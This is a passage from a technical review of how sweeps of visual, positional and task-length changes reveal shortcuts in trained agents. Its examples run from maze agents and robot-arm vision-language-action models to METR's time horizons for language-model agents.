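Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures caused the one-sided result for the red line. The textures' colors are unevenly spread across the channels, which can make an object easier to find in one channel than in another. When they trained and tested 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

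They also tested the channel explanation directly by offering these agents a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference and may have used both channels. An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the green line over the red line, and the yellow gem over a red line. The first preference predicted the second with an R² of 0.56, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. This is good evidence that the channel matters, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it chose by shape first and color second.

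Another result is harder to fit with this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible only in the red channel, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are fully visible in that channel, but only the line has the right shape. If the agents were simply detecting objects in the red channel, each should either be indifferent or prefer the line. Instead, about half the agents pursued each object, which the researchers say they can't explain.

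So "the agent prefers color" became the narrower claim that many of these agents find the goal mainly through one color channel. This claim is based on how the agents behaved with different colors, since the study didn't examine their networks.

### The same training, different preferences

The choice of channel was arbitrary, and changing the training seed was enough to change it. All the agents had learned to reach the yellow line, so their training performance didn't show that they would respond differently to a green one. These differences became obvious only when the test colors changed. Training more agents and testing them only with the red line wouldn't have revealed much of the variation, because most of them chose the gem.

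Some differences between trained agents are rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each with eleven pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained ten agents this way would have had about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

The balance between color and shape also varies with the setup. Brown and Young found that shape influenced their maze agents' choices more than color did. They trained only one seed per training sequence, but the pattern held across many sequences. Image resolution may partly explain the difference from the 2022 result. Brown and Young's 8 by 8 mazes filled images of 128 by 128 pixels, so each square was about 16 pixels wide. In the largest of the original mazes, each square was only two or three pixels wide, and the agent could hardly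 have made out a shape.

### How large is a change of color?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek set every color channel to either 0 or 255, so their study has no failure curve for gradual color changes. To see what would happen if someone tried to plot one, suppose an agent recognizes a line when its green value exceeds 128 and ignores red and blue. The agent was trained on a yellow line, with red 255, green 255 and blue 0.

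If an evaluator gradually turns the yellow line red by lowering its green value, the agent fails as soon as that value reaches 128, but it never fails if she turns the line green by lowering the red value. Both sweeps end 255 units from yellow in pixel values. If half the agents trained with the same recipe rely on the green channel and half on the red, the average failure rate rises to 50% in either sweep and stays there.

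To human eyes, the red endpoint is farther from yellow than the green one. On CIELAB, a standard scale of perceived color difference, pure red is about 114 units from yellow and pure green about 66. An orange with a green value of 143 is also about 66 units from yellow, even though it differs from yellow by only 112 in pixel values. Changes that are equally large on one scale can therefore be unequal on the other, and neither scale reflects the agent's cutoff.

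The choice of scale can also turn a threshold into a slope. Suppose the detector's output s falls smoothly around the cutoff as the green value G decreases, and the agent reaches the line with probability s:

$$s(G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G-128)/5}}$$

| Green value | Distance from yellow in pixel values | Detector output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 143 | 112 | 0.95 | 5% |
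| 133 | 122 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 123 | 132 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 113 | 142 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0 | 255 | 0.00 | 100% |

The failure rate jumps from 5% to 95% within 30 of 255 units when plotted against pixel values, but it forms a straight line when plotted against the change in the detector's output. Both plots are correct, though an evaluator usually doesn't know which internal quantity to use for the second one.

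The mismatch between scales also occurs in trained agents. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. They then changed one aspect of the house's appearance at a time, keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same. As a measure of size, they calculated how far each change shifted the distribution of color values, on a scale of 0 to 255. These are the results for agents that learned to see from scratch using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm:

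| What changed | Shift in color values | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.94 |
| Goal object's appearance | about 1 | 0.58 |
| Sky | 5.4 | 0.75 |
| Lighting | 5.6 | 0.95 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 8 to 71 | 0.59 |

A plot of failure against the size of the color shift would rise, fall back to zero and rise again. Across all agent types and changes, the rank correlation between color shift and loss of success was 0.73, mostly because the repainted surfaces had both the largest shifts and the lowest success. The correlation was 0.37 without the repaints and 0.11 among the repaints alone.

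In the goal object's row, the replacement changed both the object's appearance and its three-dimensional form. In one house, this moved the object's nearest surface by up to 0.49 meters. PPO's success there fell from 94% to 33%, but agents trained with a different method still succeeded 99% of the time, so the replacement hadn't made the task much harder. The PPO agents seem to have learned to recognize one particular bed or fridge.

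Srivastava and colleagues also added the changes one after another. PPO's success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.93 with clutter, then to 0.71 with new lighting and sky, 0.44 with new objects and 0.29 with new surfaces. The team had ordered the changes by how much each had harmed the same agents, which partly explains why success barely fell at first.

### Backgrounds and distractors in steps

Among recent studies of reinforcement-learning agents, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, come closest to changing backgrounds in steps. Their agents play a platform game in which the researchers can change the background, lighting or characters without changing the physics or the rewards. If π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees image o, and O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that visual setting ξ turns game state s into that image, then the agent behaves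 as if it had the policy

$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s)$$

A new background can affect the score only by changing which actions the agent takes in a given state. The levels don't get harder, although an altered image may hide information the agent needs.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on a black background, then tested them on a growing set of colors that started with black and added white, red, green and blue one at a time. Success fell as the set grew. Each episode has a single background, so half the episodes are still black with two colors, and a fifth are with five. An agent that always succeeds on black and always fails on other colors would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, which looks like a gradual decline even though its response to each color is all or nothing. They warn that the curve mixes successes on the old background with failures on the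 new ones.

Their other sweep varied a measurable quantity, adding between 0 and 11 moving distractors with the same shape and color as the agent's own character. Success fell progressively as distractors were added, and with seven it was 92% lower than with none. But the agent receives only one image at a time, so it may be impossible to tell which of the identical figures it controls. Some of this failure could therefore come from missing information.

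The benchmark also records how far the agent travels, which shows the effect of a strict pass mark. Image filters, such as shifting all the hues, reduced average success from 0.83 to 0.11 but reduced distance traveled by only 12%. Success requires 490 units of distance, and the best runs cover about 500, so a small loss of distance can turn a pass into a fail.

A policy that ignores the image and always moves right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time, though it earns very little reward because jumping is penalized. Agents that succeed only 11% of the time under filters do worse than this policy, so the altered images must be causing bad actions. The agents' true success rates may be even lower, since the team used each run's best result from any point during training.

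Training on more colors helps a great deal. Agents trained on black alone lost 99% of their success on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost 19%, so those backgrounds aren't inherently difficult.

### Lighting, backgrounds and cameras for robot arms

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models had to move household objects in a simulator while the team changed the lighting, the textures of the room and table, or the position and angle of the main camera. These are the success rates for six of them, in percent:

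| Model | Unchanged | Lighting | Background | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 16.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 4.3 |

A second camera on the robot's wrist seems to explain part of the resistance to new lighting. Under new lighting, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without it lost 27 points, and the version with it lost 11. With only the main camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, but success fell almost to zero with both cameras blacked out. High scores with new backgrounds are weaker evidence of good vision than they seem, because a new tabletop also wouldn't affect an arm that replays a learned movement.

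Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, and its success rate with altered cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The earlier camera failures therefore don't mean that the new views lacked the necessary information. The training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees, so the result doesn't show that the model would cope with every angle.

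The team also plots success against five difficulty levels and describes the horizontal axis as increasing intensity. But the levels come from the results of four of the models. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved, Level 2 those that three solved, and so on down to Level 5, which none solved. At level k, the average success rate of these four models on the trials used for grading is therefore

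$$\frac{5-k}{4}$$

or 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. This straight line would appear whatever the team had changed, so it isn't evidence of how the models respond to stronger lighting or a larger camera shift. The benchmark does contain physical quantities that could serve as doses. The camera moves to between 1.01 and 2 times its normal distance, for example, and turns by 2 to 10 degrees.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tests a robot policy on household tasks at preset severity levels. The policy's success rate fell from 73.8% on clear images to 55.0%, 22.5% and 0% at three levels of blur. Strong blur removes details that any policy would need, so this steady decline is at least as consistent with a general loss of competence as with reliance on a shortcut. For another type of change, the third level reduced success less than the second.

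### When failures point to a shortcut

Varying an agent's visual surroundings is evidence that it relies on a shortcut if it fails when the suspected cue changes but still performs well after equally large changes to other features. Whether two changes are equally large can depend on how their size is measured, so it's best to compare them on several measures, or to choose changes to other features that are clearly larger than the harmful one and still leave performance intact.

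The experiments with colored lines come close to this standard. Changing a yellow line to red or to green alters one color channel by 255 in both cases, but agents differ in which change affects them. Many agents also remain capable and go to the other object, which a general loss of competence wouldn't explain. The house experiment provides similar evidence for the PPO agents, because the new goal object shifted the colors less than the new lighting did but caused far more failures. However, the experiment recorded only success, so it doesn't show what the agents did when they failed.

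The platform game's results are harder to interpret. A purple background cut success by 92% and a pink character cut it by 14%, but the background fills most of the image and the character only a small part. A fairer comparison would recolor the same number of pixels in each case.

Even a well-matched comparison may not show whether an agent is using a shortcut or has learned the wrong goal. An agent that heads for whatever is bright in the green channel may have a faulty detector for the intended object, or it may have learned to seek green things.

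## Robot arms: moving the object away from its trained position

Fei and colleagues built their lighting and camera tests for vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. In LIBERO-Object, a group of ten of these tasks, the arm has to pick up a named grocery item and put it in a basket. Models trained on the demonstrations often score above 90%.

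Those scores are weak evidence of how models handle moved objects, because the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes to the starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues therefore moved the object progressively farther from its usual place. They report that the success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, dropped sharply to zero once the object was moved more than 0.2 units. A stronger model, π0.5, still had some success up to roughly 0.4 units, then also fell to zero. The paper doesn't define the unit.

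Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorized movements instead of locating the object. In one task, the arm was supposed to put a bottle of salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm took the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stands. It also moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was gibberish, such as "fdsgfdsgsd".

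The grasp at empty air is the strongest evidence here, because a model that used the camera to find the bottle should have reached for the bottle instead. The gibberish result is weaker evidence because each scene normally goes with one task, so a model could infer the task from the scene and still use the camera to find the bottle. Zhou and colleagues give no counts for these observations, so we don't know how typical they are.

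### The same sweep in centimeters

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reran the displacement sweep for π0.5. They worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm. At each distance they ran the ten LIBERO-Object tasks from 20 starting states each, which makes 200 trials:

| Displacement | Success along x | Success along y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 92.0% |
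| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

This is a steady decline rather than a collapse. The two reports don't contradict each other, since π0.5 still had some success at 0.4 units (28 cm), though about nine-tenths of the loss had already happened by that distance. Singh and Kanjilal didn't rerun OpenVLA or π0, whose success may in fact drop steeply beyond 14 cm.

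The company ragento.ai did the rerun while testing its own model, RageVLA, against π0.5. It trained RageVLA with only one seed, but there are good reasons to trust its figures for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal used the publicly released version, which succeeded in all 200 trials with the objects in their usual places. In another LIBERO-PRO test, where the requested object trades places with a different one, they found that π0.5 succeeded 19.5% of the time. That is close to the 17% on the benchmark's leaderboard and the 16.6% that an independent group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), measured in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

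The results agree less closely on the same kind of test in LIBERO-Spatial, where the arm has to pick out a bowl by its location. Zhang and colleagues measured 45.2% for π0.5, while the leaderboard gives 20%. They also didn't repeat the sweep itself or test RageVLA.

The steady decline is much weaker evidence against replay than it seems. If each of the ten tasks fails suddenly but at a different distance, the average still slopes, as it did for the robot arm with ten invented tolerances. The 59.5% success rate at 14 cm could come from six tasks that nearly always succeed and four that nearly always fail, or from ten tasks that each succeed about 60% of the time. The second pattern would suggest that the arm's aim gets gradually worse. Separate curves for each task would show which explanation fits better. Singh and Kanjilal ran 20 trials per task at each distance, enough to tell the two extremes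 apart, but they report only the averages.

The totals give a slight hint that each task tended to either always succeed or always fail at a given distance. If every task did so, the number of successes in 200 trials would be a multiple of 20. Along x, the totals from 7 to 28 cm are 182, 119, 79 and 21, all within two of such a multiple. Without this tendency, all four totals would come that close in about one sweep in 256. But the totals along y (184, 122, 37 and 14) don't show the pattern clearly, and a pattern noticed afterwards is weak evidence.

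### Curves for single objects

Zhang and colleagues tested the same released version of π0.5 and reported each object separately. In LIBERO-Goal, another group of ten tasks, they moved three objects to six new places each and ran ten trials per place. They recorded whether the gripper first closed on the right object, which they call a reach, and whether the arm completed the task. These are the results for two of the objects:

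| Object | Displacement | Reached | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 12.9 cm | 100% | 90% |
| Cream cheese | 14.5 cm | 100% | 0% |
| Cream cheese | 18.8 cm | 100% | 0% |
| Cream cheese | 26.9 cm | 0% | 0% |
| Cream cheese | 33.9 cm | 0% | 0% |
| Cream cheese | 42.0 cm | 0% | 0% |
| Bowl | 22.5 cm | 20% | 50% |
| Bowl | 23.7 cm | 100% | 90% |
| Bowl | 26.5 cm | 100% | 90% |
| Bowl | 31.1 cm | 60% | 60% |
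| Bowl | 42.8 cm | 0% | 0% |
| Bowl | 47.5 cm | 0% | 0% |

The arm always went to the cream cheese at 18.8 cm and never at 26.9 cm, which is the kind of step that an average over objects can hide. Across all three objects, 13 of the 18 places produced either ten reaches or none. The bowl shows that distance isn't all that matters, since the arm did much worse at 22.5 cm than at 26.5 cm. The new places lie in different directions, so this isn't a clean sweep of distance. (The arm completed more bowl tasks at 22.5 cm than it had reaches because it can still succeed after a first grasp in the wrong place.)

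For the cream cheese, the completion rate fell from 90% to zero between 12.9 and 14.5 cm, although the arm went to the right object every time. A single success rate therefore mixes two kinds of failure, going to the wrong place and mishandling an object that the arm has found. The mix changes with distance. Zhang and colleagues also placed ten LIBERO-Object items at six new positions each:

| Displacement | Trials | Reached | Completed |
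|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 200 | 179 | 105 |
| 20 to 30 cm | 143 | 16 | 8 |
| Over 30 cm | 246 | 0 | 0 |

With the object less than 20 cm from its trained position, at least 74 of the 95 failures happened after the gripper had closed on the right object. Between 20 and 30 cm, the gripper first closed somewhere else in at least 119 of the 135 failures. So the early part of π0.5's decline in the sweep is probably due largely to poor handling. The later part, which is the only part that looks like replay, is probably due largely to the arm going to the wrong place.

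The results also rule out exact replay for π0.5. An arm that repeated the same movement would miss an object 14 cm away, because its fingers don't open nearly that wide. Yet π0.5 put such objects in the basket in about 60% of trials. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model moves the arm toward a familiar place and adjusts the movement using what the cameras show near the gripper. That would explain why π0.5 can tolerate shifts much larger than the gripper's width, and why there is a threshold beyond which the object is too far away for such adjustments to help.

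### Where the arm goes instead

Zhang and colleagues counted where the arm ended up when two objects swapped places, testing six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks. Five of the models first closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 trials, on the moved object in 42 and elsewhere in 37.

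This is close to a full outcome split, and it measures the behaviour that the anecdote about empty air only illustrated. Nearly all the failures ended at one particular place, which the arm reached skilfully. If the arm had suffered a general loss of competence, the failures would have been scattered over many places.

The experiment doesn't show what made the arm choose that place. The model might recognize the scene and go where the object usually is in that scene, or it might read the object's name in the instruction and go where that object usually is. When only the object moves, both rules lead to the same spot, so a displacement sweep of any length would give the same curve under either rule.

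Zhang and colleagues separated the two by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object in it, one that wasn't at its own training position. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, went to the location of the scene's usual task in all 100 trials. π0 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training in 197 of 200 trials, and π0.5 did the same in 157. So the π models do respond to the instruction, but mostly by going to where the named object stood in training. This limits what we can conclude from the gibberish test, because a model can move normally without a meaningful instruction and still change course when it gets a different one.

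### Trials that no policy could pass

Singh and Kanjilal designed RageVLA so that it would not depend on objects being in fixed places. A separate perception stage finds the objects in the camera image and gives the policy a list of them and their positions. The training data consists of about 133,000 simulated trajectories, nearly all with the objects in new places.

In the displacement sweep along x, RageVLA succeeded in 98.0%, 88.0%, 90.5% and 86.5% of trials at 7, 14, 21 and 28 cm, but only 44.5% at 35 cm. Most of that drop comes from five of the ten tasks, in which the object starts more than 85.5 cm from the robot's base at 35 cm, a distance Singh and Kanjilal count as out of reach. In the other 100 trials, RageVLA succeeded 83.0% of the time, close to its rate at 28 cm. π0.5 failed in all 100, so the out-of-reach tasks don't explain its 0% success rate at 35 cm.

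If a share u of the trials is infeasible, the overall success rate is

$$S_{\text{all}}=(1-u)\,S_{\text{feasible}}$$

Between 28 and 35 cm, u jumps from 0 to 0.5, so even a perfect policy would drop from 100% to 50%. With u = 0.5 and 83.0% success on the feasible trials, the overall rate should be 41.5%, but Singh and Kanjilal report 44.5%, a difference of six trials. Either RageVLA passed six trials labeled impossible, in which case the 85.5 cm limit is a little too strict, or one of the figures is wrong. Having another controller pass a trial is a safer way to show that it is possible.

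Removing infeasible trials also changes the mix of tasks. The 83.0% at 35 cm covers five tasks, while the 86.5% at 28 cm covers ten. The five remaining tasks may be easier or harder than average, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the last 7 cm.

At 28 cm along y, one task's basket is beyond the table's edge. At 35 cm, four tasks have this problem, and a fifth doesn't load. Leaving out these trials raises RageVLA's success from 49.5% to 55.0% at 28 cm and from 26.0% to 52.0% at 35 cm. Its success at 21 cm was 83.5%, so RageVLA gets much worse along this axis even on the trials that a policy could pass.

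If another object would overlap with the target's new position, the files also move that object off the table. The table is therefore less cluttered at some distances, so the sweep doesn't vary distance alone.

### Changing an input instead of the scene

Singh and Kanjilal point out that RageVLA could achieve its high success rates by replaying movements that happen to cover the test layouts. To check this, they gave the policy a list in which each object kept its name but had the position of the next object, while the camera images stayed correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% with the objects in their usual places, and from 96.5% to 3.0% with two objects swapped.

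The false-list test is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the displacement curve. Moving an object also changes the length of the route, the angle of the grasp and sometimes whether the arm can reach the object at all. In the false-list test the physical task stayed exactly the same, so none of these can explain the drop. The test also separates two explanations that both fit a slope in the displacement sweep. If the policy replays a stored movement in a familiar layout, it should ignore the false list and still succeed about 96.5% of the time, but if it steers by the list, it should fail.

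Singh and Kanjilal say that the policy "follows the positions it is given and fails", but they report only how often it succeeded, not where the arm went. The false list contradicted the images, and nothing in the training they describe resembles such a contradiction, so the contradiction itself may have caused some of the failures. Counting how often the gripper closed at the false position would distinguish these failures from those caused by following the list.

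The policy doesn't always need the list. When Singh and Kanjilal removed it completely, success stayed at 96.5% in the usual layouts but fell to 69% in the swapped ones. The training procedure had occasionally left the list out, so the policy had practice without it, and in familiar layouts the remaining inputs were enough.

π0.5 has no separate list to shuffle, so Zhang and colleagues intervened inside its network. The instruction can affect the arm's movements by two routes. One is direct, from the words to the part of the network that produces the actions. The other runs through the image, because the network combines the words with the camera picture before the action part uses the picture. The team blocked one route at a time and left the images and the instruction unchanged. They then ran 200 trials with swapped objects, using a stricter count that leaves out reaches in two tasks where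 the object's new place was also another task's usual place:

| Blocked route | Arm went to the moved object | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 81 |

π0.5 therefore does use the image to find the moved object, but the direct effect of the instruction often pulls the arm back to the old place. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes lead to the same place there, which is why ordinary LIBERO scores can't reveal the conflict.

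In π0, neither block brought the arm to the moved object. π0 and π0.5 both tend to return to the old place, but only π0.5 seems to have usable information about the new one. The same difference appears between objects within π0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured which parts of the image the network linked to each name, and found that it linked "alphabet soup" to the soup but didn't link "BBQ sauce" to the sauce. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised reaches for the soup from 42% to 84%, but reaches for the sauce stayed at zero.

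### Flat curves that hide replay

On the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard, OpenVLA averages 0.95 when the testers change the objects' appearance or reword the instruction, and 0.00 when they move the objects or change the task. A sweep over new colors would probably have given a nearly flat failure curve, which many people would take as a sign that OpenVLA sees well enough to ignore irrelevant details.

An arm that replays a learned movement would produce the same flat curve, because new colors, new wording, and a new tabletop all leave the object where it was. A flat curve shows that the factor has little effect on the outcome, but the policy may either recognize the object in any color or hardly use visual information about it. The leaderboard's overall score makes these two cases even harder to tell apart because it averages all the tests. OpenVLA gets 0.52, almost the same as π0.5 with 0.53, although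 it never succeeds when the objects have been moved.

To tell the two apart, evaluators need to vary something that should change what the arm does. With instructions, they can ask for a different object instead of rephrasing the same request. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed identical starting states, naming each candidate object in turn. Ten robot models followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states, while choosing objects at random would give 16%. The models can score below chance because a policy that always picks the same object can't get every instruction right, whereas random choices sometimes do.

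Li and colleagues also gave the test to an agent built on the language model GPT-6, which followed every instruction in 88% of the states, so most of the requests were possible. In a larger set of trials with twelve models, 84.6% of the failures involved moving a wrong object, so the arms usually moved something even when they failed.

### When the policy gets the wrong instruction

Some of the zero scores on changed tasks have a simpler cause. LIBERO-PRO's test files contain the new goal and instruction but keep their old names, and the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the file name. Singh and Kanjilal explain that the programs people usually run pass this old instruction to the policy, which is then scored on the new task. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would fail, so these trials are infeasible, and measuring the arm's reach would not reveal this.

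The same mistake affects the test with reworded instructions. The policy still receives the original wording, so the test repeats the unchanged task, and a high score would not be evidence of robustness to wording.

Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which instruction each model on the leaderboard had received. They cite a discussion thread on the benchmark's software page in which someone tested π0.5 both ways. Its average success on changed tasks was 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one, while the result for reworded instructions stayed at 96%. They caution that nobody had peer-reviewed these figures and that they hadn't rerun them. But Zhang and colleagues, who also gave π0.5 the new instructions, got very similar results:

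| Task group | Leaderboard | Thread, new instruction | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 0% | 22% | 23.4% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1% | 53% | 54.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 1% | 10% | 10.6% |

The leaderboard therefore almost certainly understates how well π0.5 handles changed tasks. It lists π0.5's average as 1%, but the corrected average is 26%, half of RageVLA's 52%, and π0.5 does slightly better than RageVLA in the Goal and Spatial groups. OpenVLA's zeros for changed tasks may have the same cause, but its zeros for moved objects can't, because that test doesn't change the instruction.

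The disputed score is still in use. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their model succeeds in 57.4% of trials with a new task in a familiar scene, compared with 0.75% for π0.5, a figure they took from LIBERO-PRO without rerunning the test. With the corrected figure of 26%, their model's success rate would be about 2 times that of π0.5 instead of 77 times.

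## Language models: task length, puzzle size and distracting text

Researchers who run sweeps on language models usually vary factors such as task length, puzzle size or the amount of irrelevant text around a question. These are harder to measure than the distance in centimeters varied in a robot-arm sweep, and increasing any of them tends to change other things as well.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

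METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The agents it tests are language models running in software that gives them tools and lets them work in many steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is the task length at which its curve passes 50%, and its 80% horizon, T₈₀, is defined the same way.

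Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. This is the compounding-error model with minutes in place of steps, and it is the clearest example of general degradation. Success then falls exponentially:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

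The model also fixes the ratio of the two horizons at ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate model | any | about a third as long | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The Sonnet figures come from Ord's paper. The Opus figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and are based on METR's original set of tasks. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the reported value. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the constant-rate model predicts that they would be about 3 times shorter. So success seems to decline more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

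### How solid the ratio is

METR didn't measure the 27 minutes separately. It reads both horizons off a fitted curve with two parameters, the 50% horizon and a slope β:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=4^{-1/\beta}$$

In a post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on long tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. The post also gives Opus 4.5's 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, the constant-rate model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the reported 27 minutes.

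A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve. In a later note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore more than doubled, although the results on longer tasks were the same.

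Failures that don't depend on task length lower the ratio of an agent's horizons. If an agent fails 10% of tasks regardless of length, perhaps because it misreads the instructions, and otherwise fails at a constant rate, the ratio is 0.20 instead of 0.32. If it fails 16% of tasks this way, the ratio is 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5, though 16% would be a lot for such a capable agent.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody timed, 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. If some "four-hour" tasks really take one hour and others take ten, a steep decline in success looks gradual. One tentative correction lowers the strongest agents' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would increase the ratio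 of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon by about 70%. METR can't rule out much smaller or larger corrections.

The same note compared several curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a curve with one slope for all agents did best. Since the slope determines the ratio, much of the difference between Opus 4.5 and other agents may be noise. The departure from 0.32 across many agents is better evidence against a single constant rate than the striking figure for Opus 4.5 is.

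### A falling rate, or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale s sets how long the agent typically lasts, and κ sets how its failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is smaller and rises if it is larger. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have lasted, and that this effect is stronger in humans.

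The result changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other agents' despite the large gap between its horizons. A Weibull curve with exactly those two horizons would have a κ of about 0.48. The mismatch may be because the horizons come from METR's curve, which responds differently to failures on easy tasks.

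But a κ below 1 doesn't show that the failure rate falls within a task, as Ord had explained in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Averaged over all the tasks, its 80% horizon is about 41 minutes and its 50% horizon about 3 hours 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Most of the failures at short lengths are on the hard tasks, which have the 1-hour half-life, and nearly all the successes at long lengths are on the easy ones.

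METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence that its tasks are mixed in this way. It reports that, of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. METR now runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Under Ord's model, the differences in task length within that range would raise the figure to at most 7%, far below the observed two-thirds.

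Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that whenever β is at most 1, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates reproduces METR's fitted curve exactly. That condition holds whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5. The same curve can also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit all of them.

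### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives information that the curve lacks. If an agent has a constant failure rate λ on a task of length t, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2=e^{-\lambda\cdot 2t}$$

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds for every λ, so it survives averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at both lengths. Suppose an agent solves 60% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. With constant rates, two runs should both succeed on 50% of the one-hour tasks. A lower figure would suggest that the failure rate falls within tasks, and a higher one that it rises.

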